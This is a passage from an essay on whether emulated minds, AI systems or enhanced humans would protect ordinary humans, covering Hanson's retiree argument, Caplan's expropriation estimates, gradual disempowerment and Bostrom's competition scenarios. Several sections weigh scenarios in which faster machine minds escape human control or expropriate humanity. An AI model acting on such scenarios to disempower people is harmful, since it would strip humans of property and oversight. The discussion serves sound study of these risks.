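Hanson looks for that reason in the self-interest of the strong. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he describes asking his students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak, vulnerable ones of low status. Experts at a recent workshop wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something, and he asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Few people would look for one with short, stupid or sickly inhabitants, or choose it by surveying its citizens' values. They would want friends nearby, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence. Retirees have even simpler needs, because they no longer depend on anyone valuing their skills.

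Hanson argues that once machines become vastly more capable than people, humans would be in the position of retirees, and it would matter most that the machines respected property. He hopes they would keep the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. An emulation that had saved for its own old age would want courts that uphold old claims. If the courts let others seize human property because its owners had become weak, every other saver would have reason to worry that their own could be taken next.

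*Retiring Humans* describes a talk that Hanson gave to about seventy retired people. He found that many of them believed only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retirees and taking their property. He thinks people underrate the economic reasons for respecting that property.

Hanson has in mind the economy of his book *The Age of Em*, where emulations do nearly all the work and humans live comfortably at the margins. Wages would collapse while output exploded, and some invented numbers show how both could happen at once.

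Suppose a human bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year, and an em that can do the same job costs $10,000 a year in hardware, energy and cooling. Anyone who makes a copy of the em can hire it out for slightly less than the human and keep most of the difference. Someone else will then make another copy and charge less again. Copying is profitable while the wage is above the running cost, so the wage falls towards $10,000. If hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls further, and soon no human can live on it. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that wages would barely cover the cost of an em's existence, and that all humans would quickly have to retire.

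Now take property. Suppose that the world's income is $100 trillion a year, or $12,500 for each of 8 billion people. They lose all their wages and are left with assets that bring in just 0.1% of that income. Each would get $12.50 a year and starve. But growth might be extraordinarily fast. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, the economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson expects the em economy to double at least every month. Twelve doublings would make it 4,096 times larger. If humans kept the same 0.1%, each would have

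$100 trillion × 4,096 × 0.1% ÷ 8 billion = $51,200

a year, about four times what they began with. They wouldn't even need to keep their share constant. If their assets grew by 90% a month while the economy grew by 100%, each person would still have about $27,700 after a year. At today's rate of growth, by contrast, an unchanging 0.1% would take about 150 years to bring in the original $12,500. The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic of the book, thinks the monthly doubling is absurd. There are hundreds of bottlenecks, zoning rules among them, and he calls a chance of one in a million generous even if ems exist.

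Slow growth would be less of a problem than the example suggests, because humans own nearly everything now and would start with much more than 0.1%. Inequality would be a greater problem, because the $51,200 is an average, and someone who has lived on wages and owns no assets would get none of it. Food prices could also rise as fast as incomes, since most of the new output might be computation and ems might compete for land and energy. That would benefit people who own farmland but not people who rent.

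Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever human workers can. Its author guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The forecast covers only wages, and people with other income could still live well.

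How good this future sounds depends partly on how it is described. In his 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan complains that Hanson writes of robots dominating the world when he is really predicting a great life for biological humans. In a later exchange on Econlib, Caplan adds that nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars themselves.

### Whether the law would hold

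General Motors shareholders can rely on courts and police that would keep working during a strike by the car workers. Retired humans would have no such outside protection if ems ran the courts. Human judges would be far too slow, because a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed and experience nearly three years in one human day.

Caplan turns this speed into an argument against the retiree hope. Suppose that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Because ems live through millennia in one human year, he puts the chance of expropriation at around 40% a year. His figure corresponds to about 100 generations:

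1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With generations of 25 years and a speed of exactly 1,000 times that of humans, a year would contain only 40 generations, and the chance would be about 18%. That is still alarming, but the 0.5% risk per generation is invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If the risk were 0.01% per generation, the total over 100 generations would be only about 1%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Property law might become more secure as more ems came to rely on it, or less secure as they forgot their human friends.

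Hanson replied that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the book, and that a "reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expects the age of ems to last only a year or two of human time, and he says he can tell us little about what comes afterwards. His forecast therefore covers only a year or two of retirement, while someone aged 30 would need the law to hold for another fifty years, through whatever replaced the ems.

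Hanson claims that ems would be reluctant to rob us because they need property law themselves. A reader of *Retiring Humans* noticed another weakness in this claim, which is that machines could use a very clear characteristic to tell who is in their group. If ems took property only from humans, other ems would have little reason to fear for their own. Nazi Germany did something like this when it took the homes and businesses of its Jewish citizens while its courts went on enforcing contracts among everyone else. Bostrom's continuum would not help here either, since there are no half-emulated people between the two groups.

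Hanson has a partial answer. He expects ems to lose their mental flexibility after about a subjective century of work, and some to then retire to slower, cheaper hardware and live on their savings. These retirees would be as unproductive as the humans and depend on the same law, so an attack on idle property owners would threaten them too. They would also have friends and copies among the ems still working. Hanson also thinks ems with direct social ties to ordinary humans would be more reluctant to harm them.

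Caplan predicts that most ems would in effect be slaves. Humans would decide which brains to copy and under what conditions the copies woke up, and few humans would feel much sympathy for software. Owners could choose docile personalities, which would make an organised rebellion unlikely. They could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death to find out how much they could achieve, and punish any other copy that fell short. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, with humans "fabulously rich and safe".

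His two criticisms are consistent, because the 40% applies to the world as Hanson describes it, where ems are more or less free. But human safety in that world depends on ems upholding a law that protects the ems too. In Caplan's world, it depends on humans keeping control of workers who outnumber them and think a thousand times faster, and nothing else protects humans if that control fails.

Hanson doubts that terror would get good work from ems. He says threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and nobody uses them to motivate the few hundred most productive people alive, who are the best comparison for ems. Caplan replies that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they delivered the bomb quickly. A reader named Peter McCluskey raised the more awkward difficulty that an owner who checked on ems once a day would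 see them only once every three or four of their years, like an employer waiting for a ship to return from a very long voyage. Competition would also push owners to give up the control their safety depended on, because a firm that waited for human decisions would lose business to one whose em managers could act alone.

### When humans have nothing to sell

The AI-risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that humans would have nothing to offer machines much more capable than themselves. Economists' standard reply is the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can concentrate on what it does best.

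*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains two limits of the principle that both sides can gain from trade. A strong party has no need to trade with someone whose resources it can take, and trade can benefit both sides at a price too low to live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark gives the example of British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Some wage would have kept them all employed, but it wouldn't have paid for their feed.

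Hanson can accept most of this objection, because his retirees don't live by selling their labour. Pensioners in rich countries also eat well without producing anything. Unlike horses, they own property, but they keep it because other people enforce their claims. The objection therefore shows that trade in labour couldn't support humans, who would have to depend entirely on what they own.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could also help to keep the peace. They think that under current law humans and AI systems would probably be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, although both would do better in peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The two sides could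 then make many small deals, and each side would have something to gain from the next one.

The earlier example of a first strike, with losses of 100 and 20 and a threshold of 20%, shows why this might work. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 30 to a side and that any war would end it. A side would then lose 50 by striking first and 130 by being attacked, so the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 130, or about 38%. But if one side gains nothing from the trade, its threshold stays at 20%. Legal rights of this kind would therefore do the least to restrain the stronger side once humans had nothing left to sell.

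### Institutions that stop needing people

A state might also keep all its laws but gradually stop serving the people it was set up to protect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI replaces human work, even without a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. The argument should apply equally to ems, or to any other group that made ordinary people unnecessary.

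People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms must please people to sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more than voting does, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society that didn't need its people.

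Their evidence includes "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them, and they can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less answerable to its citizens. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI that replaces labour would weaken society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power.

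Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but control a shrinking part of the economy, much as in the retirement Hanson describes. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains that keep humans alive. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, since people who have lost their influence cannot stop the decline.

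*Gradual Disempowerment* also challenges the obvious remedy of taxing the machines and sharing out the money. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses several such schemes, including a universal basic income that recipients might not be allowed to borrow against, so that they couldn't trade away their future payments. This would address the danger that cleverer parties might acquire retirees' property through legal deals. But if everyone lived on payments from the state, citizens would depend on it economically and lose their own economic power over it. They would then have a greater need for a trustworthy government, which would have less reason to be trustworthy.

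Savings might not give people much influence either. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a theory of when automation can finance its own growth without money from workers. It treats this as separate from whether people still have jobs, so workers could become unimportant as investors while still earning wages.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposed corporate form for AI agents against the charge that it would hasten human disempowerment. It argues that humans could still vote, elect representatives, regulate AI and tax the income from automation. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on workers, since an AI system may have no leisure to choose over work when the tax rises. Current law does give people these powers. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that votes, even if people kept them, would count for less once officials relied on AI systems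 for advice, drafting and enforcement, and that the state could then ignore voters with few consequences.

*Life after work*, an essay by Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, offers a stronger reply. When families no longer needed their children's wages, societies sent the children to school and outlawed most child labour. Children as a group became less useful economically and were treated better afterwards. But they are a special case, because the adults in charge were their parents and schooling made them more productive later. Genetically enhanced people might similarly look after their unenhanced parents and grandparents out of affection. It's harder to expect this from software a thousand generations removed from any human.

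*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A slow decline would give people time to notice and object while they still had some power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that firms and states that held back would lose to those that didn't, and that companies enriched by AI would use their money to shape policy and public opinion. Those pressures would make resistance difficult, but voters might still succeed in the early stages.

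The argument is weakest for modest genetic enhancement, because unenhanced people would still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and many would be closely related to the enhanced. It is much stronger for ems and AI systems, which could take over every job at once. Unenhanced people may therefore be safest under modest genetic enhancement, where they would be least likely to have to live off savings like Hanson's retirees.

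### What history can show

Both sides of this debate cite the history of the aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class controlled the politics of almost every society and lived on rents. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that humans who owned everything in an AI economy would be a similar class. Owning nearly all the old capital didn't keep the aristocrats dominant when industry arrived, and he doesn't expect ownership to keep humans dominant by default. A reader commenting on *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that it is hard to find any group that lost all its economic power and kept its political power.

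*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the same example more hopefully, to suggest that humans could lose their dominance peacefully and share power with AI systems to their mutual benefit. British aristocrats mostly lost their dominance peacefully, and many of their descendants are still rich. The French and Russian aristocracies fared much worse. Even the British case offers limited comfort, because aristocrats who lost their land had the same abilities as the people who displaced them, and so could become bankers or marry into industrial families. Retired humans would not have the same abilities as the AI systems that displaced them.

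Colonial history is less encouraging. In much of Australia and North America, settlers wanted the land but had little use for the labour of the people living on it, and they often killed those people or drove them out. The settlers had courts and property law but seldom applied them equally to the people they displaced. This is probably the closest precedent for a powerful group that doesn't need a weaker one, and it shows that law can work well within the powerful group without protecting the weaker one.

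The Neanderthals are the only well-studied case in which our ancestors shared the world with another human species that then disappeared. Some details make it look peaceful. Kornienko notes that the two species had the same number of chromosomes and had children together about 100,000 years ago and again about 50,000 years ago, although their DNA differed roughly three times as much as that of two people today. Some of those children had descendants, since all modern populations outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA. The Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* probably contributed a good deal to their disappearance, largely by being better able to cooperate and innovate. If so, and if there was no massacre, the case supports Hawking's fear of losing a competition more than the fear of genocide.

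The Neanderthals' disappearance is a poor guide to a future with enhanced humans. Neither Neanderthals nor modern humans had courts, property registers or pensions at the time, so we can't learn from their history whether such institutions would protect a weaker group. The process was also slow enough for the two populations to interbreed over many generations. Genetically enhanced people could interbreed with everyone else, but ems could not. Researchers still disagree about the causes, and the lack of evidence of violence is only weak evidence that there was none, because most people who died 40,000 years ago left no remains that anyone has found.

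## The case that post-human minds would keep human nature

Courts and markets might protect ordinary humans from minds with almost any values. Some optimists have a more direct reason for hope. They expect the minds that replace us to be our descendants and to take after us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the best-known statement of this idea, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that our "artificial progeny" would usurp the human race, and he welcomed the prospect.

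Moravec thinks people inherit culture as well as DNA. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and lately machines, and Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, says it already makes up by far the larger part of the information in us. He thinks culture could carry on without biology once there are fully intelligent robots, which he describes as "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, uses nearly the same words. In a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, a writer for Wired suggested that these machines would bring about our demise. Moravec called them "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents' generation.

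Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, says a robot's values would come from small programs called conditioning modules. These would make the robot more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a good result, and less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a bad one. Whoever wrote the modules would choose the robot's likes and dislikes. Moravec would build all of corporate law, including human rights, into companies run by robots, so that the companies had no desire to cheat. The companies would also have to please human customers to pay their taxes.

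These controls would work only on Earth. Moravec proposes that people who want to enhance themselves beyond broad human limits should give up their vote and their legal standing as humans, take a severance payment and leave for space, where these "Exes" could redesign themselves as they liked. He still expects them to "remain humanly decent", because nobody would choose to become a psychopath and a good reputation is useful. A person can keep up relationships with about 200 others, but an Ex could remember billions, so one that cheated would soon find nobody willing to deal with it. Each Ex would also keep a rarely altered "constitution" of basic principles while changing everything else about itself.

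Reputation gives an Ex a reason to deal honestly with anyone it may need later, but not to love anybody or enjoy music, and it offers little protection to those who have nothing to trade. Moravec expects an Ex that falls behind its neighbours to be eaten, and he thinks this could routinely happen to humans who stay on Earth too long before converting. He also expects constitutions to evolve as the Exes with the most effective ones spread, so even in his account selection eventually determines which human principles survive.

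The poet Brad Leithauser (1989) pointed out in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, that Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals inside a robot, and then drops the quotation marks. A large robot that got a pain signal whenever it came near people would keep away from them, which might make it safe, but we wouldn't know whether it felt anything. Human children inherit a brain from their parents as well as a culture, but Moravec's robots would inherit only the culture.

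### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's ems would also inherit the human brain. *The Age of Em* assumes fast and cheap computers, good brain scanners, and accurate models of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. None of these technologies requires anyone to know how billions of cells together produce jealousy or a talent for arithmetic. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em will have the mental habits of the person scanned, even if no one knows what causes them.

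Old software is a helpful comparison. A company can run a forty-year-old payroll program on a new computer by imitating the old computer's circuits, even if everyone who understood the program has retired. The program will calculate wages as it always did, including any mistakes. But the company would struggle to make the program do something else, because changing one part might break another.

Hanson thinks brains would be like this. Owners of ems could make "a limited set of tweaks", such as enlarging or shrinking a brain region, but couldn't usefully reorganise the whole. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, and that some inclinations are more likely to weaken. He expects the most deeply entrenched features to last longest, namely those that support social life, serve as shared standards, or are common to most mammals. For example, an em that changed how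 it read faces would probably find it harder to work with everyone who hadn't.

If employers can't redesign a mind, they have to get better workers mainly by choosing better people to copy. Hanson expects the people chosen to be about as elite as Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. They would tend to be smarter, more agreeable and harder-working than people today, and more likely to be married, religious and early risers.

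This kind of selection could change the population without changing any individual brain. Suppose one person in 500 has no wish for children and is happy to work twelve hours a day. That is 16 million of the world's 8 billion people, more than enough to supply all the originals the economy needed. If employers copied only them, every em would have an ordinary human brain, but a trait that matters a great deal to us would have changed almost everywhere. By Daniels's test, the em population would no longer have human nature. So the difficulty of editing brains protects individual minds from change much better than it protects the mix of minds in the population.

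### A thousand originals and a monthly doubling

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. That is about one original person for every eight million people now alive. He thinks 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks would provide enough competition to cause the wage collapse he predicts.

The figure assumes competitive markets and little regulation of copying. It also assumes that a thousand people are varied enough to fill every job, which Hanson believes, according to Reason. If governments limited the number of copies, or if many jobs needed unusual combinations of skills, ems would be copied from more people and would be closer to humanity's present mixture. Hanson considers both possibilities only briefly.

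One of the two arguments for his other famous figure, an economy that doubles in a month or less, is based on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods. Our economy can't grow that fast because factories can't make workers, but an em economy could make workers as fast as it made machines.

The other support is the history of growth. In one of several conversations about AI that the game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars* (2023), paraphrased, Hanson says that the economy doubled every quarter of a million years 20,000 years ago, every 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and every 15 years today. Growth therefore became 250 times faster in the first jump and about 67 times faster in the second. Another jump of either size would shorten today's doubling time to

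15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 22 days, or 15 years ÷ 67 ≈ 82 days.

Hanson's estimate is close to the faster of these. But two past jumps are very little evidence, and they don't show that a third will happen.

The speed of the em economy also limits how far ahead Hanson's forecast about human nature applies. The em era would last only a year or two, but most ems would experience about a thousand years in that time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016). Human customs have changed enormously in the last thousand years, while human brains have changed very little, so it's plausible that em brains would stay human for that long if nobody could redesign them. Hanson expects the next era to differ from the em era as much as the em era differs from ours.

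He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, which would give ems time to dominate the economy. That now looks wrong, since AI has advanced very quickly and whole brain emulation is still hypothetical. His account of what an em would be like could still be right, but ems are now less likely to be the first minds to replace us, so his later argument about AI matters more.

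### What ems would keep

Hanson expects ems to "reject many of the values we hold dear". He argues that it took strong social pressure to turn our foraging ancestors into farmers who accepted hierarchy and long hours of work. In his account, as people in industrial societies got richer, they felt that pressure less and drifted back towards forager attitudes, such as a taste for leisure, travel and variety. Ems would be poor, so Hanson expects them to become more like farmers. They would value honour, order and religion more, and sharing and consensus less, though their attitudes to sex would stay closer to those of foragers.

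Ems would have a stranger attitude to death. Short-lived copies, made at the start of the working day and deleted or retired by the end of it, would do most of their work. Hanson thinks an em would regard this as choosing not to remember part of the day. The reviewer for Reason doubts it, because each copy would be a fully aware mind, and thinks the practice could cause serious conflict. The doubt is reasonable, since fear of death is surely among our most entrenched traits. Hanson's argument requires that fear to adapt to new circumstances while love and friendship stay much as they are.

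Ems would mostly keep human drives and emotions, one of the three things that people may mean by human values. Their norms would change. Many of the changed norms would look familiar to a medieval farmer, but some, such as moral outrage at the theft and copying of minds, would be new. The activities that people enjoy for their own sake would survive only in part. Hanson expects ems to fall in love, enjoy their friends, tell stories, sing in groups and swear at work, but he thinks their interest in art, sex and parenting might shrink. Em children would be rare, because ems reproduce by copying adults.

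Someone who thinks raising children is the best part of life could accept all these predictions and still consider the em world a great loss. People usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and Hanson thinks the em world does well by those standards. He also expects most ems to be glad to be ems.

Leithauser suspected that even the art we kept would mean less to us. He argued that we can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across the centuries because we share their characters' helplessness against death. An em that could afford to save a copy of itself every five minutes would share less of that helplessness. He may be too pessimistic, since the *Iliad* moves people who have never been to war. But even a mind that kept all its emotions could lose some of its reasons for having them.

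### From copied brains to trained machines

Hanson applied the idea of inheritance to AI in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), taking the term "mind children" from Moravec and Marvin Minsky. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape their own behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, he says, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He argues that because we want AI systems to share our world, we are giving them tendencies to express and value things like awe, laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy. When those systems help to build better ones, they will tend to pass these tendencies on, so Hanson concludes that they are literally our descendants. Noema's *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?* takes a similar view, but includes our hates and prejudices in what AI inherits.

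In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), Hanson gives a commercial reason to expect post-human minds to keep human nature. Early AI systems will take over roles that humans used to fill, so they will have to suit the people around them. He therefore expects them to share many of our values, habits and styles of thought. On his account, their values should drift along with ours while they are a small part of the economy, and will keep drifting with less influence from us once they dominate it.

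Hanson's definition of genes makes it too easy to conclude that AI systems are our descendants. Accounting is part of our culture and shapes behaviour, so a system that passed on only our accounting rules would count as a descendant. Even if AI systems are our descendants in this sense, they may not have inherited anything we care about.

Inheriting human culture is also very different from inheriting a human brain, because the culture was made by and for people who already had human feelings. An em, or emulated human brain, would start with hunger, loneliness and affection, or at least the circuits for them. An AI system trained on human writing gets many descriptions of these feelings, but whether it also gets anything like the feelings is an open question.

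One commenter on Grace's blog post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* makes a similar objection, arguing that raising children mostly works because the brain's structure and growth limit what a child can learn to be, and that present AI systems have no such limits. Another replies that imitation seems to be working for language models so far, and that what matters is whether developers can instil human values in AI at all, however well the comparison with children holds. The second commenter is probably right about where the disagreement lies. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases critics as saying that training a mind reveals little about what it will want under other conditions.

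In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He sees something consistent in how humans have adapted to their surroundings throughout history, and attributes it to human biology. If he is right, this history gives us some reason to trust ems, whose minds would work like ours, but much less reason to trust AI.

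### Which changes would be a loss

Hanson and Katja Grace, an AI researcher, discuss which changes in values we should mind. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggests that the things people want as a means to other things have always changed, while a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, has changed much less. She enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind if she came to like another food instead, but she wants to keep enjoying what she eats. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

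Hanson asks Grace for an example of a change that worries her, and she suggests AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson points out that people already want profit. Grace thinks they want it mainly so that others will like them. Hanson replies that people don't know which of their goals are basic. They may want profit in order to be liked, or the reverse, and if they can't tell which, they can hardly accuse an AI of wanting profit for the wrong reason.

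Grace then imagines a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She is sure it would lack whatever she cares about, even though she isn't sure what that is. Her confidence seems reasonable, because people often can't explain why they love someone but still know that a cardboard cut-out would be no substitute.

Hanson suggests that a wish for status might explain Grace's own behaviour about equally well. Grace replies that the difference is whether anyone is having an experience they enjoy. Hanson thinks this would be very easy to get, because if customers want machines that have experiences, companies will make machines that at least seem to have them, and the easiest way to do that may be to make machines that really do. Grace suspects that people might prefer a cook or chauffeur who felt nothing.

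Hanson's market argument also conflicts with his later claim that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. If that claim is right, customers couldn't check whether they were paying for a conscious mind, and a company could sell them only the appearance of one. A language model can already describe joy convincingly because it has learned from people who felt it.

Hanson's best argument is that he can find no principle for deciding how broadly to describe the things we value. Someone who loves a hip hop song might not mind if people forgot it, as long as they still liked hip hop. That person might not mind losing hip hop if people still liked music, or losing music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that let them show skill. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

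The lack of a stopping point makes it hard to write down exactly which values the future must keep, but it doesn't make every future acceptable. A car park is clearly not a forest, even though nobody can say how many trees make one. The ledger world contains no enjoyment of any kind, so it fails even under Hanson's broadest description.

By the end, much of their disagreement is about facts. Hanson says that ChatGPT cares whether Star Trek is better than Star Wars because we made it care. Grace says it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson predicts that its descendants will honestly and vividly feel our old disputes and continue them forever. If he is right, Grace has less to fear, though he admits that any descendants, human or AI, might forget what matters to us. Whether we should accept that risk for their sake is a separate moral question.

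### Whether minds would stay hard to edit

Hanson expects inherited human nature to fade eventually. He thinks human values could change to any degree over time, with no "unmodifiable human core" to prevent it. The weakest premise in the case is that the difficulty of editing brains would delay this change in ems (emulated human brains).

Moravec didn't accept that post-human minds would keep human nature. In *The Universal Robot* he describes a patient whose mind a robot surgeon moves into a computer, one layer of brain at a time. The patient turns up a control marked "speed" until they are thinking 10,000 times faster. Conversations with old friends then take far too long, so the patient edits their own mind to delay boredom and adds memory to hold ever longer trains of thought. Soon the friends complain that the patient has become more like the machines than like a human. Moravec's surgeon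 understands the brain thoroughly, whereas Hanson's engineers copy brains they don't understand. If that understanding came before the copying or soon after it, owners could change a copied mind's motives almost from the start.

They might not need to understand much. Breeders turned wolves into dachshunds without knowing about DNA, and ems would be far easier to experiment on than wolves. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of an em at 1,000 times human speed and tests a different change in each for a week of the copy's time. Each round would take about ten minutes, so the laboratory could run about 143,000 trials a day. If it started with Hanson's 1,000 useful tweaks, it could test every pair in three and a half days.

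Testing all combinations of three would take more than three years, longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. Complexity could protect human nature in this way, because the number of combinations grows much faster than anyone's ability to test them. But a laboratory with 100,000 copies could test all the combinations of three in about twelve days, and an economy with billions of ems could run many such laboratories. Some harmful effects might take ten years to appear, but a copy running at that speed would live through those years in less than four days. The trials would be horrible for many of the copies, and laws or moral outrage might prevent them. In that case, the law would protect human nature more than the brain's complexity would.

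The premise already fails for AI systems, since developers routinely change their models' behavior through further training. Any human traits in these systems will last only as long as whoever controls their training wants to keep them.

Hanson's premise that ems would be hard to edit is testable, perhaps first on animals. If researchers could emulate a mouse, they could try to remove its attachment to its young and see whether it still learned mazes and found food as well as before. Weakening the attachment wouldn't be enough to refute Hanson, who allows for weaker inclinations, and antidepressants already reduce sexual desire in many people who go on doing their jobs well. But if researchers could remove one major motive after another without impairing the brain's other abilities, he would be wrong. If thousands of attempts all left the animal confused or helpless, his premise would be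 much better supported, at least until someone worked out how the brain was organised.

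## The case that competition would strip human values away

Hanson expects emulated minds to stay human while brains remain hard to edit. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks what would happen once people could copy minds, edit them and take them apart, and the results had to compete for a living. He argues that competition might gradually remove everything we care about, even if nobody started a war and technology kept improving.

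Bostrom doesn't claim that this will happen, but he wants to weaken the belief that further change will be good because past change has been. People who hold this belief point out that evolution has led from microbes to conscious minds, and that culture has since brought longer lives and more knowledge. He calls the belief Panglossian, after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*.

His first objection is that the progress so far may have been luck. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Anyone able to wonder about this would still live on one of the other planets and look back on billions of years of success. We would have the same long record whether life usually flourishes or almost never does, so we can infer very little from its length. His second objection is that a trend can stop. Even if intelligent life was almost bound to arise, whatever favoured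 consciousness and play in the past might not favour them in future. The rest of his paper examines this possibility.

### Minds that outsource themselves

In Bostrom's first scenario, some people become ems and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate an em's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the standard spreads. An em that is slow at arithmetic hires an arithmetic module, later a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and runs its life. Some ems prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient, and competition gradually displaces them.

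The economy could end up full of structures more intricate than any brain, yet contain no conscious beings. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations, which we value only for what they do for people and close without regret when they stop being useful. He calls the result "an uninhabited society". He thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons, so it is the lack of consciousness that would make this society a catastrophe.

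The scenario depends on unknown facts. An arithmetic module might need so much tailoring to a particular language module that the most efficient combination would be roughly a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to count on it, because human minds are adapted to brains that can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to each other. It is also unclear when consciousness would disappear. Using a calculator doesn't make people less conscious, and outsourcing arithmetic presumably wouldn't make an em less conscious either. The loss would have to come at some later step, perhaps without anyone noticing.

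In the second scenario, workers stay conscious but have no fun. Bostrom thinks much of life's meaning comes from things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. We enjoy these things because doing so helped our ancestors leave descendants. If that enjoyment stopped being an advantage, minds without it would outcompete minds that had it, perhaps by working without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

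Such workers might still be happy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against imagining how we would feel in their place, because owners could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of a drug. Ems would have whatever mood was most productive. If that was joyful eagerness, their world could be close to paradise, especially as virtual palaces and beaches would be cheap. But the most productive mood might be an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Most people today say in surveys that they are quite or very happy, but cheerfulness may have evolved partly to advertise good health and social standing, which ems might not need to do. Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain could disappear if AI replaced ems and some other system of motivation worked better.

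### Why play and art have survived so far

People have competed for thousands of years without giving up activities such as dancing. Bostrom argues that this is partly because human nature is in evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires no longer match what would give us the most descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stopped changing, evolution would probably close this gap by giving people a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture might close it sooner. The Hutterites, for example, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman.

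This disequilibrium has helped to make us rich. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, which has happened because people want few children and children take many years to grow up. Neither limit would apply to ems. If their numbers doubled every day while the economy doubled every month, after ten days there would be 1,024 times as many ems and only about 1.26 times as much output, so average income would fall to roughly 1/800 of its earlier level. In practice, income would stop falling when it reached the cost of running an em, as in Hanson's forecast. A few ems with a strong wish to copy themselves would be enough to cause this fall.

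At that point, an em that spent an evening on music would have fewer copies. People can spend evenings this way now because their incomes are far above subsistence, so the survival of leisure today is weak evidence that it would survive in an economy full of ems.

But our distant ancestors danced and joked even though they were not rich. A common explanation is that such behaviour is a hard-to-fake signal. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health. Wit or dancing may likewise show off a good brain or body. If future minds still needed to impress each other, they might keep art and play for that reason.

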